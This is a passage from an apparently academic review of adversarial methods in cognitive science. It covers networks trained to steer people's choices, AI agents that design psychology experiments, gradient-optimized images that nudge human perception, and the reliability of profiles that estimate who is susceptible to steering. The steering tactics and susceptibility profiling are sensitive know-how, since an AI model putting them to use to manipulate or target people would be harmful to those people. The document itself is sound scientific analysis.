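In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely it was that each digit appeared in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. When both networks were of the common kind that only learns to label images, people usually saw nothing recognizable in the images, which was evidence against both networks. The network that best predicted people's ratings had learned what each digit looks like and chose the digit that best accounted for the image. A second experiment, with small photographs and 60 people, favoured a network that combined the two kinds of learning.

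No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did. Both winners did worse on ordinary images than some networks trained only to label images, so testing on ordinary images alone would have led to a different winner.

The same idea could help researchers choose a surrogate for the two-button game. They could search for a schedule that should steer 70% of choices to the target according to one surrogate but 45% according to another, then test it on people. If people chose the target 68% of the time, the second surrogate would be a poor basis for an adversary. When an adversary fails in an ordinary adversarial test, researchers can't tell whether the surrogate was inaccurate or people resisted being steered.

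*ATLAS* (2026) applied a search for disagreement to simulated players that learn from rewards, including Q-learners. It fitted several small, interpretable networks to the players' choices, then picked the experiments on which the networks disagreed most. It found good models with about a tenth as many experiments as random testing, and it outperformed experiments designed by experts. However, people may not follow fixed rules as the simulated players do.

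A related method uses an adversary against the model of the person instead of the person. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, had people predict the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones, 50 times in a row. They fitted a small recurrent network to people's predictions and then searched for the kind of sequence on which the network did worst compared with an ideal learner:

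regret = accuracy of the ideal learner − accuracy of the network

They gave the chosen sequence to 100 new people, added the results to the data, refitted the network and repeated the process. The first data came from sequences with no pattern, like tosses of a biased coin. The search then chose a sequence that alternated almost perfectly between 0 and 1. A player who only counts how often each item appears does badly on such a sequence.

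People did better than the network predicted on every sequence the search chose, which shows that training an adversary on a surrogate can exaggerate people's weaknesses. Encouragingly, by the sixth round, refitting the network to the new data barely changed its regret on the chosen sequence, which suggests that the search had settled. Dezfouli and colleagues had conjectured that such a loop would often converge, and it did here, at least for a simple task with four adjustable settings.

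The study used 1,400 people across all 14 types of sequence. Networks trained on the sequences from the search had a smaller worst-case error than networks trained on randomly chosen sequences. That comparison probably favours the search, because the tests included sequences it had found, which the other networks had never seen. But the network trained on the search's sequences also matched people's choices more closely on two further sequences that neither network had trained on, even though the network trained on random sequences had a third more data.

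### AI agents that revise theories

With all these methods, people still have to turn the results into a theory. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, tried to automate that step too. Their system, AutoCog, tests its theories by having people choose between two products based on expert ratings, the same kind of task as in their search with Centaur.

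AutoCog starts with two rival theories, each consisting of a description in words and a short program that makes choices. Two agents built on a language model each argue for one theory. Each agent designs an experiment that should favour its theory and a statistic to measure the advantage. The system simulates both theories on the proposed experiment and normally accepts it only if 25 participants would be enough to tell the theories apart. It then recruits 25 people online, collects their choices and compares them with the simulations. Another agent decides which theory did worse and whether to repair its program or replace the theory, and the cycle repeats.

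Five cycles required ten experiments and 250 people, who received about $200 in total. In one run, the experts rated products on a scale with several steps, and AutoCog produced a theory of diminishing returns, in which people shrink large ratings before weighting each one by the expert's reliability and adding them up.

Suppose two equally reliable experts rate product A at 1 and 4 and product B at 0 and 5. Both products total 5, so someone who adds the ratings has no preference. If people respond to the square root of each rating instead, A scores 1 + 2 = 3 and B scores 0 + 2.24 = 2.24. They should then prefer A, because the step from 0 to 1 counts for more than the step from 4 to 5.

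Jagadish and colleagues then registered three predictions and an analysis plan before collecting new data. The first experiment, with 50 people, used pairs of products for which the new theory and an older one predicted opposite choices. People's choices matched the new theory's predictions 63% of the time against Take-The-Best, 68% against Tallying and 63% against a rule that adds up the weighted ratings without shrinking them.

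In the second experiment, 100 people chose between products in pairs like A and B, and picked the one with the advantage at the low end 58% of the time. The third prediction was that a given difference between products would matter less if all the ratings were higher. People chose the predicted product 77.4% of the time with low ratings and 74.5% with high ones. This is weak support, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.3 to 6.1 points, includes zero.

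Most studies of trained adversaries don't include a sequence like this. The principle can be stated in one sentence, it makes predictions that the older theories don't, and a second experiment with new participants confirmed at least two of them. But that experiment used the same kind of task, so it is not known whether the principle holds for other kinds. AutoCog's principle is also less surprising than it may seem, because it applies an existing idea, diminishing sensitivity, to a new setting. As Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge, that idea is central to prospect theory, a well-known account of risky choice.

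AutoCog's success depended a good deal on the experiments it designed. In a test on simulated participants with known strategies, the full system identified a habit of repeating the last choice in all three runs, and a rule of following the least reliable expert in two of three. With randomly generated experiments, it found neither in any run. It found Take-The-Best every time with either kind of experiment, perhaps because the language model already knew that theory well.

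This familiarity may be a disadvantage when the aim is to find unknown weaknesses. AutoCog had much more trouble with strategies that psychologists seldom discuss. For simulated participants who went against the majority of experts, its theories were still far off after five cycles, and it needed 20 to get closer. A trained adversary isn't biased toward textbook theories, but it can't produce a verbal description of what it has found.

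### When good predictions leave the explanation open

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *AUTO-PSYCH*, built a similar system and ran it three times on people, so the runs can be compared to see whether an automated search gives the same answer each time. Participants saw two sequences of coin flips and judged which looked more random. A fair coin is as likely to produce heads-tails-heads-tails as any other sequence of four flips, but regular sequences seem less random to most people.

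The system began with four models based on published theories. One agent proposed new models, another proposed 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and a program picked the pairs with the highest expected information gain. This quantity measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which model is right:

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σᵣ P(r | c) × H(M | r, c)

H(M) is the uncertainty (entropy) about which model is correct before the participant answers, c is a pair of sequences, and r is a possible answer. With two equally likely models, H(M) is 1 bit. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that a participant picks the first sequence and the other gives 10%. Either answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If the models instead give 60% and 50%, the expected gain is about 0.007 bits, roughly seventy times smaller.

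After each experiment, a critic agent looked for differences between the best model's simulated answers and people's, and a theorist agent revised the model. Each of the three runs had three rounds with 40 people each, and each round's data took less than an hour to collect.

All three runs produced a model that fitted better than the four original ones, although the third run's model was only slightly better. Prystawski and colleagues then combined the data from all the runs. The best new model accounted for 66% of the variation between pairs of sequences, compared with 56% for the best original model. Since people's answers are noisy, no model could have accounted for much more than 80%.

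But the runs produced different explanations of why people answer as they do. In the first two, the winning models compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. In the third, the winner estimates how much more likely the sequence is to come from a fair coin than from some regular process, and it rates a sequence lower if heads and tails are too evenly balanced. The models' predictions were still similar, with a typical difference of at most 9 percentage points. Prystawski and colleagues think future experiments might distinguish the models.

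The same doubt applies to an adversary's success. Two training runs might produce adversaries that each steer 70% of choices, one by relying on early rewards and the other by relying on timing. A researcher who trained only one would report its tactics as the explanation. Training several and comparing them would require no additional participants.

A search for disagreement also has a limitation, because it never runs an experiment on which all its theories agree. Suppose every available model of the two-button game predicts that a certain schedule will steer people 75% of the time. The expected information gain is zero, so AUTO-PSYCH would skip the schedule, but a trained adversary would choose it. Testing it on real players would then either confirm a weakness that AUTO-PSYCH missed or show that the models share a mistake.

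## Images optimized to mislead human vision

Vision researchers have tried to mislead people with a single picture, whereas an adversary in a choice game steers them over many trials. The researchers calculate which small changes to a photograph's pixels would make an image-recognition network misclassify it, then show people the altered photograph. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly by optimization so that a classifier gives a chosen wrong answer.

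The network serves as the surrogate, although nobody fitted it to human behaviour. It was trained on photographs that people had labelled, which is a weak reason to expect it to depend on the same features as people do.

### Following the gradient

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers from 0 to 255, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. A network turns these numbers into a probability for each class, such as 95% for "dog" and 1% for "cat". Because the network is a formula, a computer can work out its gradient, which shows how the probability of "cat" would change if any one number went up slightly. Using the gradient to search for a misleading image doesn't need reinforcement learning, since a single image involves no sequence of moves to plan.

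Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made their pictures by repeating one small step:

X(new) = clip( X(old) + α × sign(∇ log P(target)), X₀ − ε, X₀ + ε )

X₀ is the original photograph, P(target) is the probability the network gives to the wrong class, and ∇ is the gradient. The sign is +1 for each number in the image that should go up and −1 for each that should go down, and α is the size of the step. The clip keeps every number within ε of its original value. If a pixel's red value starts at 120, α is 1 and ε is 2, three upward steps would take it to 123, but the clip holds it at 122.

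Changes this small can work because there are so many of them. Suppose moving any one number by one level shifts the log-odds of "cat" by 0.0001. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the answer is "cat" and the chance that it isn't.) With ε = 2, moving all 196,608 numbers in the direction that favors "cat" shifts the log-odds by about 39, enough to turn a very confident "dog" into a very confident "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the log-odds by about 0.09. Real networks don't add up their inputs this simply, but the example shows why a network can classify a picture correctly despite random noise and still get it wrong after a tiny optimized change.

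Nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain, so the images have to be optimized against neural networks and then transfer to people. Such images often transfer between networks, even ones with different designs or training data, and an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another.

### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimized each picture to fool ten networks at once. They also added a layer to the front of each network that blurs the picture outside its centre, as the eye does, so that the optimization couldn't rely on detail people can't see.

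The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. At this speed people make mistakes even with unaltered photographs, so a small additional influence can show up in their answers. With ε = 32, participants could see the changes on the screen.

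Any visible pattern laid over a photograph might cause errors just by making the photograph harder to make out. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also turned the adversarial pattern upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern changes the photograph by the same amount and has nearly the same statistics, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the photograph they were meant to alter. On two networks that hadn't been used to make the patterns, the original pattern succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped one changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

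People made more errors with the original pattern than with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues reported the same data again in 2023 as their first experiment, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference.

Flipping the pattern doesn't settle the question, however, because the original might cover the most important parts of a picture, such as a cat's ears, while the flipped one covers the background. Veerabadran and colleagues considered this possibility and gave 50 people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs. The error rate was still 13.5% with the original pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one.

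Another condition in the 2018 experiment avoids the problem by making both answers wrong. Participants in a cat-or-dog session might see an aeroplane that the search had pushed towards "dog" (here with ε = 40). Merely obscuring the aeroplane would give them no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", yet people chose the target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The effect was clear when they answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly.

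### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, with ε between 2 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They took part online, on screens of different sizes and at different distances, so the researchers had optimized the pictures to keep their effect when rotated, shrunk or shifted. Each of the three experiments had about 390 participants and addressed a weakness in the others.

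In one experiment, the photograph showed a cat, and the search had made one version more cat-like to the networks and the other less so. When asked which version looked more like a cat, people agreed with the networks 53 to 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The question is a natural one for a photograph of a cat, but people might simply have picked the sharper picture.

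In the next experiment, the photograph showed something other than a cat, and the search had pushed one version towards "cat". The other version carried the same pattern flipped left to right. People leaned towards the networks' choice by 5 to 7 points. The researchers found that distortion didn't explain people's choices, although a separate test confirmed that the unflipped version looked more distorted.

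The last experiment is the most convincing. Participants saw two versions of an image, each altered towards a different wrong class, such as "dog" and "bottle". In some blocks they chose which version looked more like a dog, and in others which looked more like a bottle. Someone who always preferred the sharper or stranger picture would give the same answer to both questions and score 50%. Participants changed their answers with the question, and again agreed with the networks 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

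People's tendency to choose the version the networks favoured grew with ε but was reliable even at ε = 2, where no pixel value changed by more than two levels out of 255. In the last experiment, people chose that version 52% of the time at ε = 2, while a network that hadn't been used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Inattention accounts for a little of this gap, since people who aren't looking answer at random.

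When the researchers showed single altered pictures and asked what was in them, people made few errors, even at ε = 16. The forced choice reveals the pixels' influence because both versions show the same omelette, so only the altered pixels can favor one over the other. But the question of which omelette looks more like a cat has no correct answer, so a lean of two points shows that the pixels influenced people without showing an error in judgment.

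### How the answer options change the result

A further drawback of forced choice is that the experimenter picks the options. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed how much this matters, mostly with fooling images. These contain patterns or static and no recognizable object, yet a network labels them with great confidence.

Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people can work out which labels the network will give such images. In one of their experiments, participants matched 48 images to 48 labels, and close to 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. But agreeing with the network on just two images was enough to be counted in that group. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would be counted under the same scoring. On average, participants agreed with the network on about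 5 of the 48 images, compared with one expected from guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues then changed the labels people could choose from. The network labeled one image, a glowing orange curve, a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other three labels are drawn at random, and across ten images of this kind people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also suited the picture ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had those three labels among its 1,000 options and still chose "volcano" with over 99% confidence.

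Dujmović and colleagues also found images on which people did no better than chance, including static that two well-known networks labelled confidently. Choosing images that at least nine of ten networks agreed on didn't improve people's performance either. When the rival labels were plausible, people picked the networks' label less often than chance. But the researchers chose those rival labels by eye, and someone who looks for tempting alternatives can push agreement below chance, so hand-picked labels don't give a neutral measure. Random labels don't give one either.

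This objection is weaker against the experiments with photographs. Elsayed and colleagues used similar classes, such as cats and dogs, so a vague hint of fur couldn't have decided the answer. Dujmović and colleagues accept that result but consider the effect small, because people's accuracy dropped by less than 10% while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. The last side-by-side experiment used pairs that were easier to tell apart (dog and bottle, sheep and chair, cat and truck, elephant and clock), so a trace of rough texture might be enough to make one version of a photograph seem more like a dog than a bottle. Asking people to choose between "dog" and "wolf" would show whether the altered pixels carry more specific information.

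### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that none of this shows adversarial examples for people. They apply the definition that machine-learning researchers use for networks. Take any image i that the observer f classifies correctly, and choose any other class t. A targeted adversarial example is then a change δ such that

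f(i + δ) = t and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is small. With a large ε the task is trivial, because one could replace the whole picture with a picture of the target.

Most pictures that fool people don't meet the conditions "any image" and "any other class". Hard images, such as a badly lit animal against a cluttered background, cause mistakes without any optimization. Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like both a rabbit and a duck, work only because someone found or drew that particular picture, and visual illusions depend on special arrangements of lines or shapes. By contrast, an attacker can alter almost any photograph to make an ordinary network give almost any answer.

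Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no tiny change can make people see a crocodile in a photograph of bananas, though they say they would love to be proved wrong. In a convincing demonstration, viewers would choose between "banana" and "crocodile", the picture would appear at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and no pixel value would change by more than 1% of the scale (about 2.5 levels out of 255). Changes this small easily fool a standard network.

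No experiment so far has met this standard with people. The changes in the 2018 experiment were more than twelve times too large. It also showed pictures too briefly, let them extend well beyond the centre of gaze, and used related classes. People were right only about 75% of the time even without an attack. The side-by-side experiments at ε = 2 stayed within the limit and had unlimited viewing time and unrelated classes, but people didn't misclassify anything.

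Wichmann and Geirhos defend the conjecture mainly by arguing that people recognize objects largely by shape, and a tiny change to each pixel can't move an outline very far. They grant that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether it is true. Every attack on people so far was optimized against something other than a person, so a failed attack may only mean that the surrogate was a poor one. Elsayed and colleagues made this point about viewers with unlimited time, who may be truly robust or may have weaknesses that the networks used as surrogates can't reveal. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each person's visual system might have its own adversarial examples, which remain hidden because optimizing a picture against one individual is so hard.

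### Networks trained to resist attack

If the surrogate is the problem, images optimized against a better one should affect people more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks that had gone through adversarial training, in which an attack alters each photograph and the network learns to give the altered version the original photograph's label. These networks ignore most of the tiny changes that fool ordinary ones. An attacker therefore has to make larger changes, which often look meaningful to people.

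The limit on the changes took a different form. On a scale where every number in the picture runs from 0 to 1, the search had to keep the total distance from the original within a budget:

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ) ≤ 30

The search could spread the allowed change thinly across the image or concentrate most of it in a few places. Two of the photographs are typically about 130 apart, and no two pictures of this size can be more than 388 apart. Random noise that moves a picture a distance of 30 hardly affects what people recognize in it.

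In the experiment, 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the search aimed only to move people away from the original class, about 90% of their answers were a different class. When it aimed at a particular one of the other eight, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Pictures optimized on an ordinary network, with the same limit on the size of the change, had almost no effect. Moving each photograph the same distance in a straight line towards a real picture of the target also had almost no effect, so the search was much more efficient than mixing two photographs.

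The success rate was still 55% when the original photographs were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media instead of the usual collection. Results were also largely the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect didn't depend on haste.

This comes closer to the strict definition than anything else, since it starts from ordinary photographs and aims at chosen classes under reasonable viewing conditions, but it allows changes that are too large. Changing every pixel value by the permitted 1% would use only 3.9 of the budget, so a budget of 30 is nearly eight times too large. Spread evenly, that budget would allow each value to change by about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

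It is also doubtful whether people were making a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues treated the judgment a person makes with no time limit as correct, so an answer counts as an error if the person would correct it after a longer look. Here, looking longer made little difference, at least up to 800 milliseconds. Perhaps the search had added enough of a dog's features to the picture for "dog" to be a fair description. In that case, the experiment shows that a surprisingly small physical change can alter what a picture depicts, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in human vision.

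The same doubt affects tests of how robust a network is. Engineers who run these tests usually assume that changing pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255 never alters what a person would see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks of this size on one robust system "not infrequently" changed how the pictures looked to people as well. This is an informal observation, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the tests sometimes count a network's answer as wrong when people would give the same answer.

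### How far robust networks resemble people

Later work supports the idea that robust networks depend on features people use, though most of it doesn't involve misleading anyone. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated pictures that look very different from a photograph but that a network treats as nearly the same. People recognized the pictures better when they came from a robust network than from a standard one. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust network to teach people to categorize pictures. It started beginners on easier pictures, with the features that marked each category enhanced, and gradually removed this help. People trained this way finished sooner and were more accurate on new, unmodified pictures.

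McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted many networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs. The networks predicted the brain responses about equally well, but tiny optimized changes to the pictures revealed differences between them. Changes that disrupted one standard model mostly failed on the others, while changes made using robust models transferred and altered the pictures in meaningful ways. Accuracy scores were a similarly poor guide to Centaur's value as a surrogate. The study ran no new tests on people, so its claim that the robust models capture real directions in human vision is still a prediction.

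Altered images have also been tested directly on neurons in monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites in a macaque's visual cortex, fitted a network to the recordings overnight, and showed the same animal altered photographs the next day. The changes were hard to see and were meant to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others. They largely succeeded, with an intended effect about two and a half times the size of the side effects. The network correctly predicted which targets would be easier to reach but overestimated the strength and precision of the effect. Unlike in the two-button game, a difference between populations can't explain the overestimate, because the network was fitted to recordings from the same animal a day earlier.

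Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits on the border between two answers, such as 3 and 5, and collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people. In a further experiment, they fitted a separate network to each of 18 people, using that person's judgments of 500 digits. They then searched for digits that one member of a pair should read as a 3 and the other as a 5. Among the digits on which the pair split between these two answers, the share on which each person gave the intended answer was about 12% higher than with digits not tailored to the pair. By Wichmann and Geirhos's definition, these images are ambiguous, not adversarial. The results do suggest that a network can learn something about how one person sees from a few hundred of their answers that it couldn't learn from the average.

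*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most serious evidence against robust networks as surrogates. The study searched for pictures that four of the best robust networks classified differently, as Golan and colleagues had done with digits. An image generator produced 1,008 realistic pictures, including ones that one network confidently classified as a lion and another as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each network's answers matched theirs about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other people predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time.

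Every picture set two networks against each other, and a participant had to side with one of them, so the four networks' rates had to average about 50%. Figures near 50% are therefore not as bad as they sound. The experiment could still have shown that one network was right and the others wrong. In a simulation where people followed one of the networks, that network scored 86% to 88%. In the actual experiment, none of the four stood out, even on pictures where the participants were unanimous.

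A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's answers matched each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also found no sign that networks with better robustness scores matched people more closely.

This is consistent with the large effects reported in 2023. Adversarial training only teaches a network to ignore small changes to real photographs. It doesn't teach the network how to handle pictures that differ more from those photographs, and a search for disagreement leads to such pictures. A robust network can therefore predict well which changes people will notice and still be wrong about many of the pictures an optimizer finds.

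### Shape, edges and the statistics of pictures

These pictures do influence people, possibly because the networks resemble the brain in structure, or because both learned from the same regularities in how the world looks. Veerabadran and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing two network designs. Convolutional networks pass small local filters over a picture, a design inspired by the visual cortex. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, which the visual cortex isn't known to do.

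Pictures from convolutional networks were not more effective than those from self-attention networks, although they should have been if structure were the reason. People leaned towards the target 51.5% of the time with the convolutional pictures and 52.5% with the self-attention ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When 396 people saw one picture of each kind side by side, at ε = 16, they clearly preferred the self-attention version as the more cat-like or dog-like.

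The reason may be that self-attention networks rely more on shape. In a test that gives an object the texture of a different one, they classified by shape somewhat more often than convolutional networks did (46.9% against 41.7%). Their changes to the photographs also followed edges more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever version had more edges in its altered pixels. That correlation was weak (0.16), so edges can be only part of the explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, regardless of the mechanism that detects them.

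People's reliance on shape would also explain why the effects differ so much in size. A change of two levels per pixel can strengthen an edge or roughen a texture, but it doesn't move the object's outline, so people who judge mainly by outline shift by only a point or two. An ordinary network gives texture much more weight, and its answer changes completely. The larger changes allowed in the 2023 experiment let a robust network add new contours, and then most people's answers change too. On this reading, the images work through cues that people and networks share, but only the networks are extremely vulnerable to tiny changes.

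## Measuring which people are susceptible, and to what

Average steering rates hide large differences between players. RaCaS steered 69.8% of choices toward the target, but individual players' rates had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the rates followed a bell curve, about one player in eight chose the target less than half the time. A short test that identified such players beforehand would be useful, but it could work only if they are harder to steer in general, and the spread alone doesn't show that. Luck could produce much of the spread, because a player who finds the target's first few rewards keeps pressing the target and finds more, while an identical player who misses them may settle on the other button.

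### From choices to a profile

Computational phenotyping fits a model to each person's choices. The fitted parameters, such as learning rate and choice randomness, make up the person's computational phenotype. They can distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. For example, anxious people might avoid gambles because they dislike uncertainty or because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, cite a study of patients with pathological anxiety in which the fitted parameters pointed to dislike of uncertainty rather than greater weight on losses.

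The work starts with choosing a task, and a model whose parameters bear on the weakness in question. For the two-button game, the learning rate in Q-learning is an obvious candidate. Suppose two people both value the right button at 0.5, and the adversary withholds its rewards on their next three presses there. Each miss multiplies the value by 1 − α:

Learning rate 0.1: 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.36

Learning rate 0.5: 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.06

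If the left button's value stays at 0.5 and β is 5 for both people, the first person still presses the right button about a third of the time, and the second only a tenth of the time. The second person will take about ten trials on average to try the right button again, compared with three for the first. After one short run of misses, the adversary can therefore hide rewards on the right button with little risk that the second person will find them.

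The second person, who learns faster, is also easier to win back. A single reward would raise the second person's value from 0.06 to 0.53, but the first person's only from 0.36 to 0.43. A high learning rate therefore makes people more vulnerable to some tactics but less vulnerable to others. An adversary that needs an early preference to survive many later misses would do better against the slow learner, once that preference has formed.

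The next step is to find the parameters that make each person's choices most probable. This is hard with short games because different parameters can predict nearly the same behaviour. Suppose both buttons start at zero and the first press brings a reward. A person with a learning rate of 0.2 and a β of 5 then has a 73% chance of repeating the press. So does a person with a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 2, because the chance depends only on the product of the two numbers at that point. After a second reward the chances are 86% and 82%, a difference that takes many presses to detect.

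When data are scarce, researchers often use a hierarchical model, which estimates the group's parameters along with each person's and pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group average. Suppose one person's choices alone give an estimated learning rate of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.2, and learning rates in the group average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person's own data get a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. This prevents many large errors, but it makes unusual people, the ones a risk profile is meant to find, look fairly ordinary until they have made many choices.

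Researchers then check parameter recovery by simulating players with known parameters, fitting the model to the simulated choices, and seeing whether they get the same parameters back. Ger and colleagues did this with 30 simulated players, including some whose parameters jumped or drifted during the game. Their network estimated choice randomness more accurately than two other methods. Its advantage in estimating the learning rate was smaller and could have been due to chance.

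Good recovery shows only that the fitting works when players follow the model. Schurr and colleagues found that a standard model of a go/no-go task described people well in their first session but not over the following weeks. They had to change the model so that getting nothing counted as a reward when the alternative was a loss, and as a punishment when the alternative was a gain. Testing people only once would not have revealed the problem with the original model.

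### Stability over weeks

A personal risk profile is useful only if it lasts. The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which researchers calculate by testing the same people at least twice:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance between sessions comes from changes that everyone shares, such as improvement with practice, while error variance comes from changes that differ from person to person. An ICC of 1 means that each person got the same score in every session, and an ICC near 0 means that the scores are almost no use for telling people apart.

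The 17-point spread in steering rates is compatible with almost any ICC. A spread of about 17 points could come from standard deviations of 15 points in players' underlying rates and 8 points from luck, which gives an ICC of 0.78, or from 5 and 16 points, which gives an ICC of 0.09. Steering the same players twice would distinguish these cases, but neither Dezfouli and colleagues nor Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report doing so. A simpler first check would be to run the adversary many times against one unchanging simulated player, since any spread in those results would be luck.

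The strength of an average effect does not predict its ICC. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in and are slower when the word names a different colour. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) notes that a multi-laboratory replication project reproduced this effect in every attempt. When Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart, the size of the slowdown had an ICC of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. Other well-known effects had much lower ICCs. An effect is easy to replicate when nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, but that similarity also makes it hard to rank people by how strongly they show it.

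People's scores are usually more stable on questionnaires than on behavioural tasks. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* summarizes a retest by Enkavi and colleagues in which questionnaires had an average reliability of 0.80 and tasks 0.45. But a stable score only helps identify susceptible people if it also predicts whom an adversarial agent can steer, and a score from a questionnaire about impulsiveness may not.

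The best evidence on how stable fitted parameters are comes from Schurr and colleagues, who had 90 people do seven tasks every week for 12 weeks. The ICCs of the 19 parameters ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Attitude to risk and impatience for money were very stable. In the task most like the two-button game, the weight people gave to the difference in value between the options had an ICC of only 0.49. That weight works much like β in the softmax rule, so it is probably one of the parameters that matter most to an adversary.

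Studies disagree about how stable a person's learning rate is. Schurr and colleagues found an ICC of 0.90 in their go/no-go task, after excluding about a quarter of the participants for poor performance. *EMOTICOM*, a set of tests of emotion, motivation and social judgment, reports 0.15 for learning from wins and −0.27 for learning from losses. The difference may come from the tasks or the fitting methods, but either way, a learning rate from any one game can't be treated as a fact about the person. Behaviour towards other people was more stable in the EMOTICOM tests. The offers people made when splitting a sum of money had an ICC of 0.71, so a profile might work better in something like the trust game.

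Some of the change over time is related to practice and mood. In the two-option task of Schurr and colleagues, all three parameters rose with practice, so people came to rely more on the values they had learned. This should earn them more in a fair game but might make them easier to steer in a rigged one. In the go/no-go task, people responded at random less often on days when they felt better.

A shared practice effect lowers the ICC even when it doesn't change the ranking. If three people score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the first session and each gains 0.3 by the second, their order and the gaps between them stay the same, but the ICC is 0.47. A low ICC is therefore stronger evidence against using a fixed cut-off ("anyone above 0.5 is at risk") than against ranking people who have had equal practice.

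The fitting method also makes a large difference. Schurr and colleagues estimated their ICCs with a hierarchical model that links each person's sessions, so each week's estimate draws on that person's other weeks. When they refitted the data without these links, every ICC fell, and most dropped below 0.5. They consider the first method more accurate, which is reasonable for a study with 12 sessions per person. Someone profiling a new person after a single session has no other weeks to draw on, so the lower ICCs are probably a better guide to the reliability they would get.

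### How much a profile could predict

Unreliable measures limit any correlation between them. A formula that Charles Spearman devised in 1904, which Hedge and colleagues use, gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose a parameter has a reliability of 0.5 and the steering rate has a reliability of 0.6. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed one would be only √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.55. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers could expect to observe about 0.27.

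A correlation of 0.55 is high for psychology but not very useful for sorting individuals. If both measures follow a bell curve and a researcher splits people into a more susceptible half and a less susceptible half, about 69% will be in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing.

The ceiling is probably lower still for tasks where people make errors without an adversary. Hedge and colleagues gave students a task much like the key-pressing one, and the rate of wrong presses had an ICC of 0.76 in both groups, which is good by these standards. But susceptibility isn't the number of errors a person makes. It is the number of extra errors the adversary causes, so measuring it means subtracting one score from another, and the difference is usually less reliable than either score. If the two scores vary equally across people:

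reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

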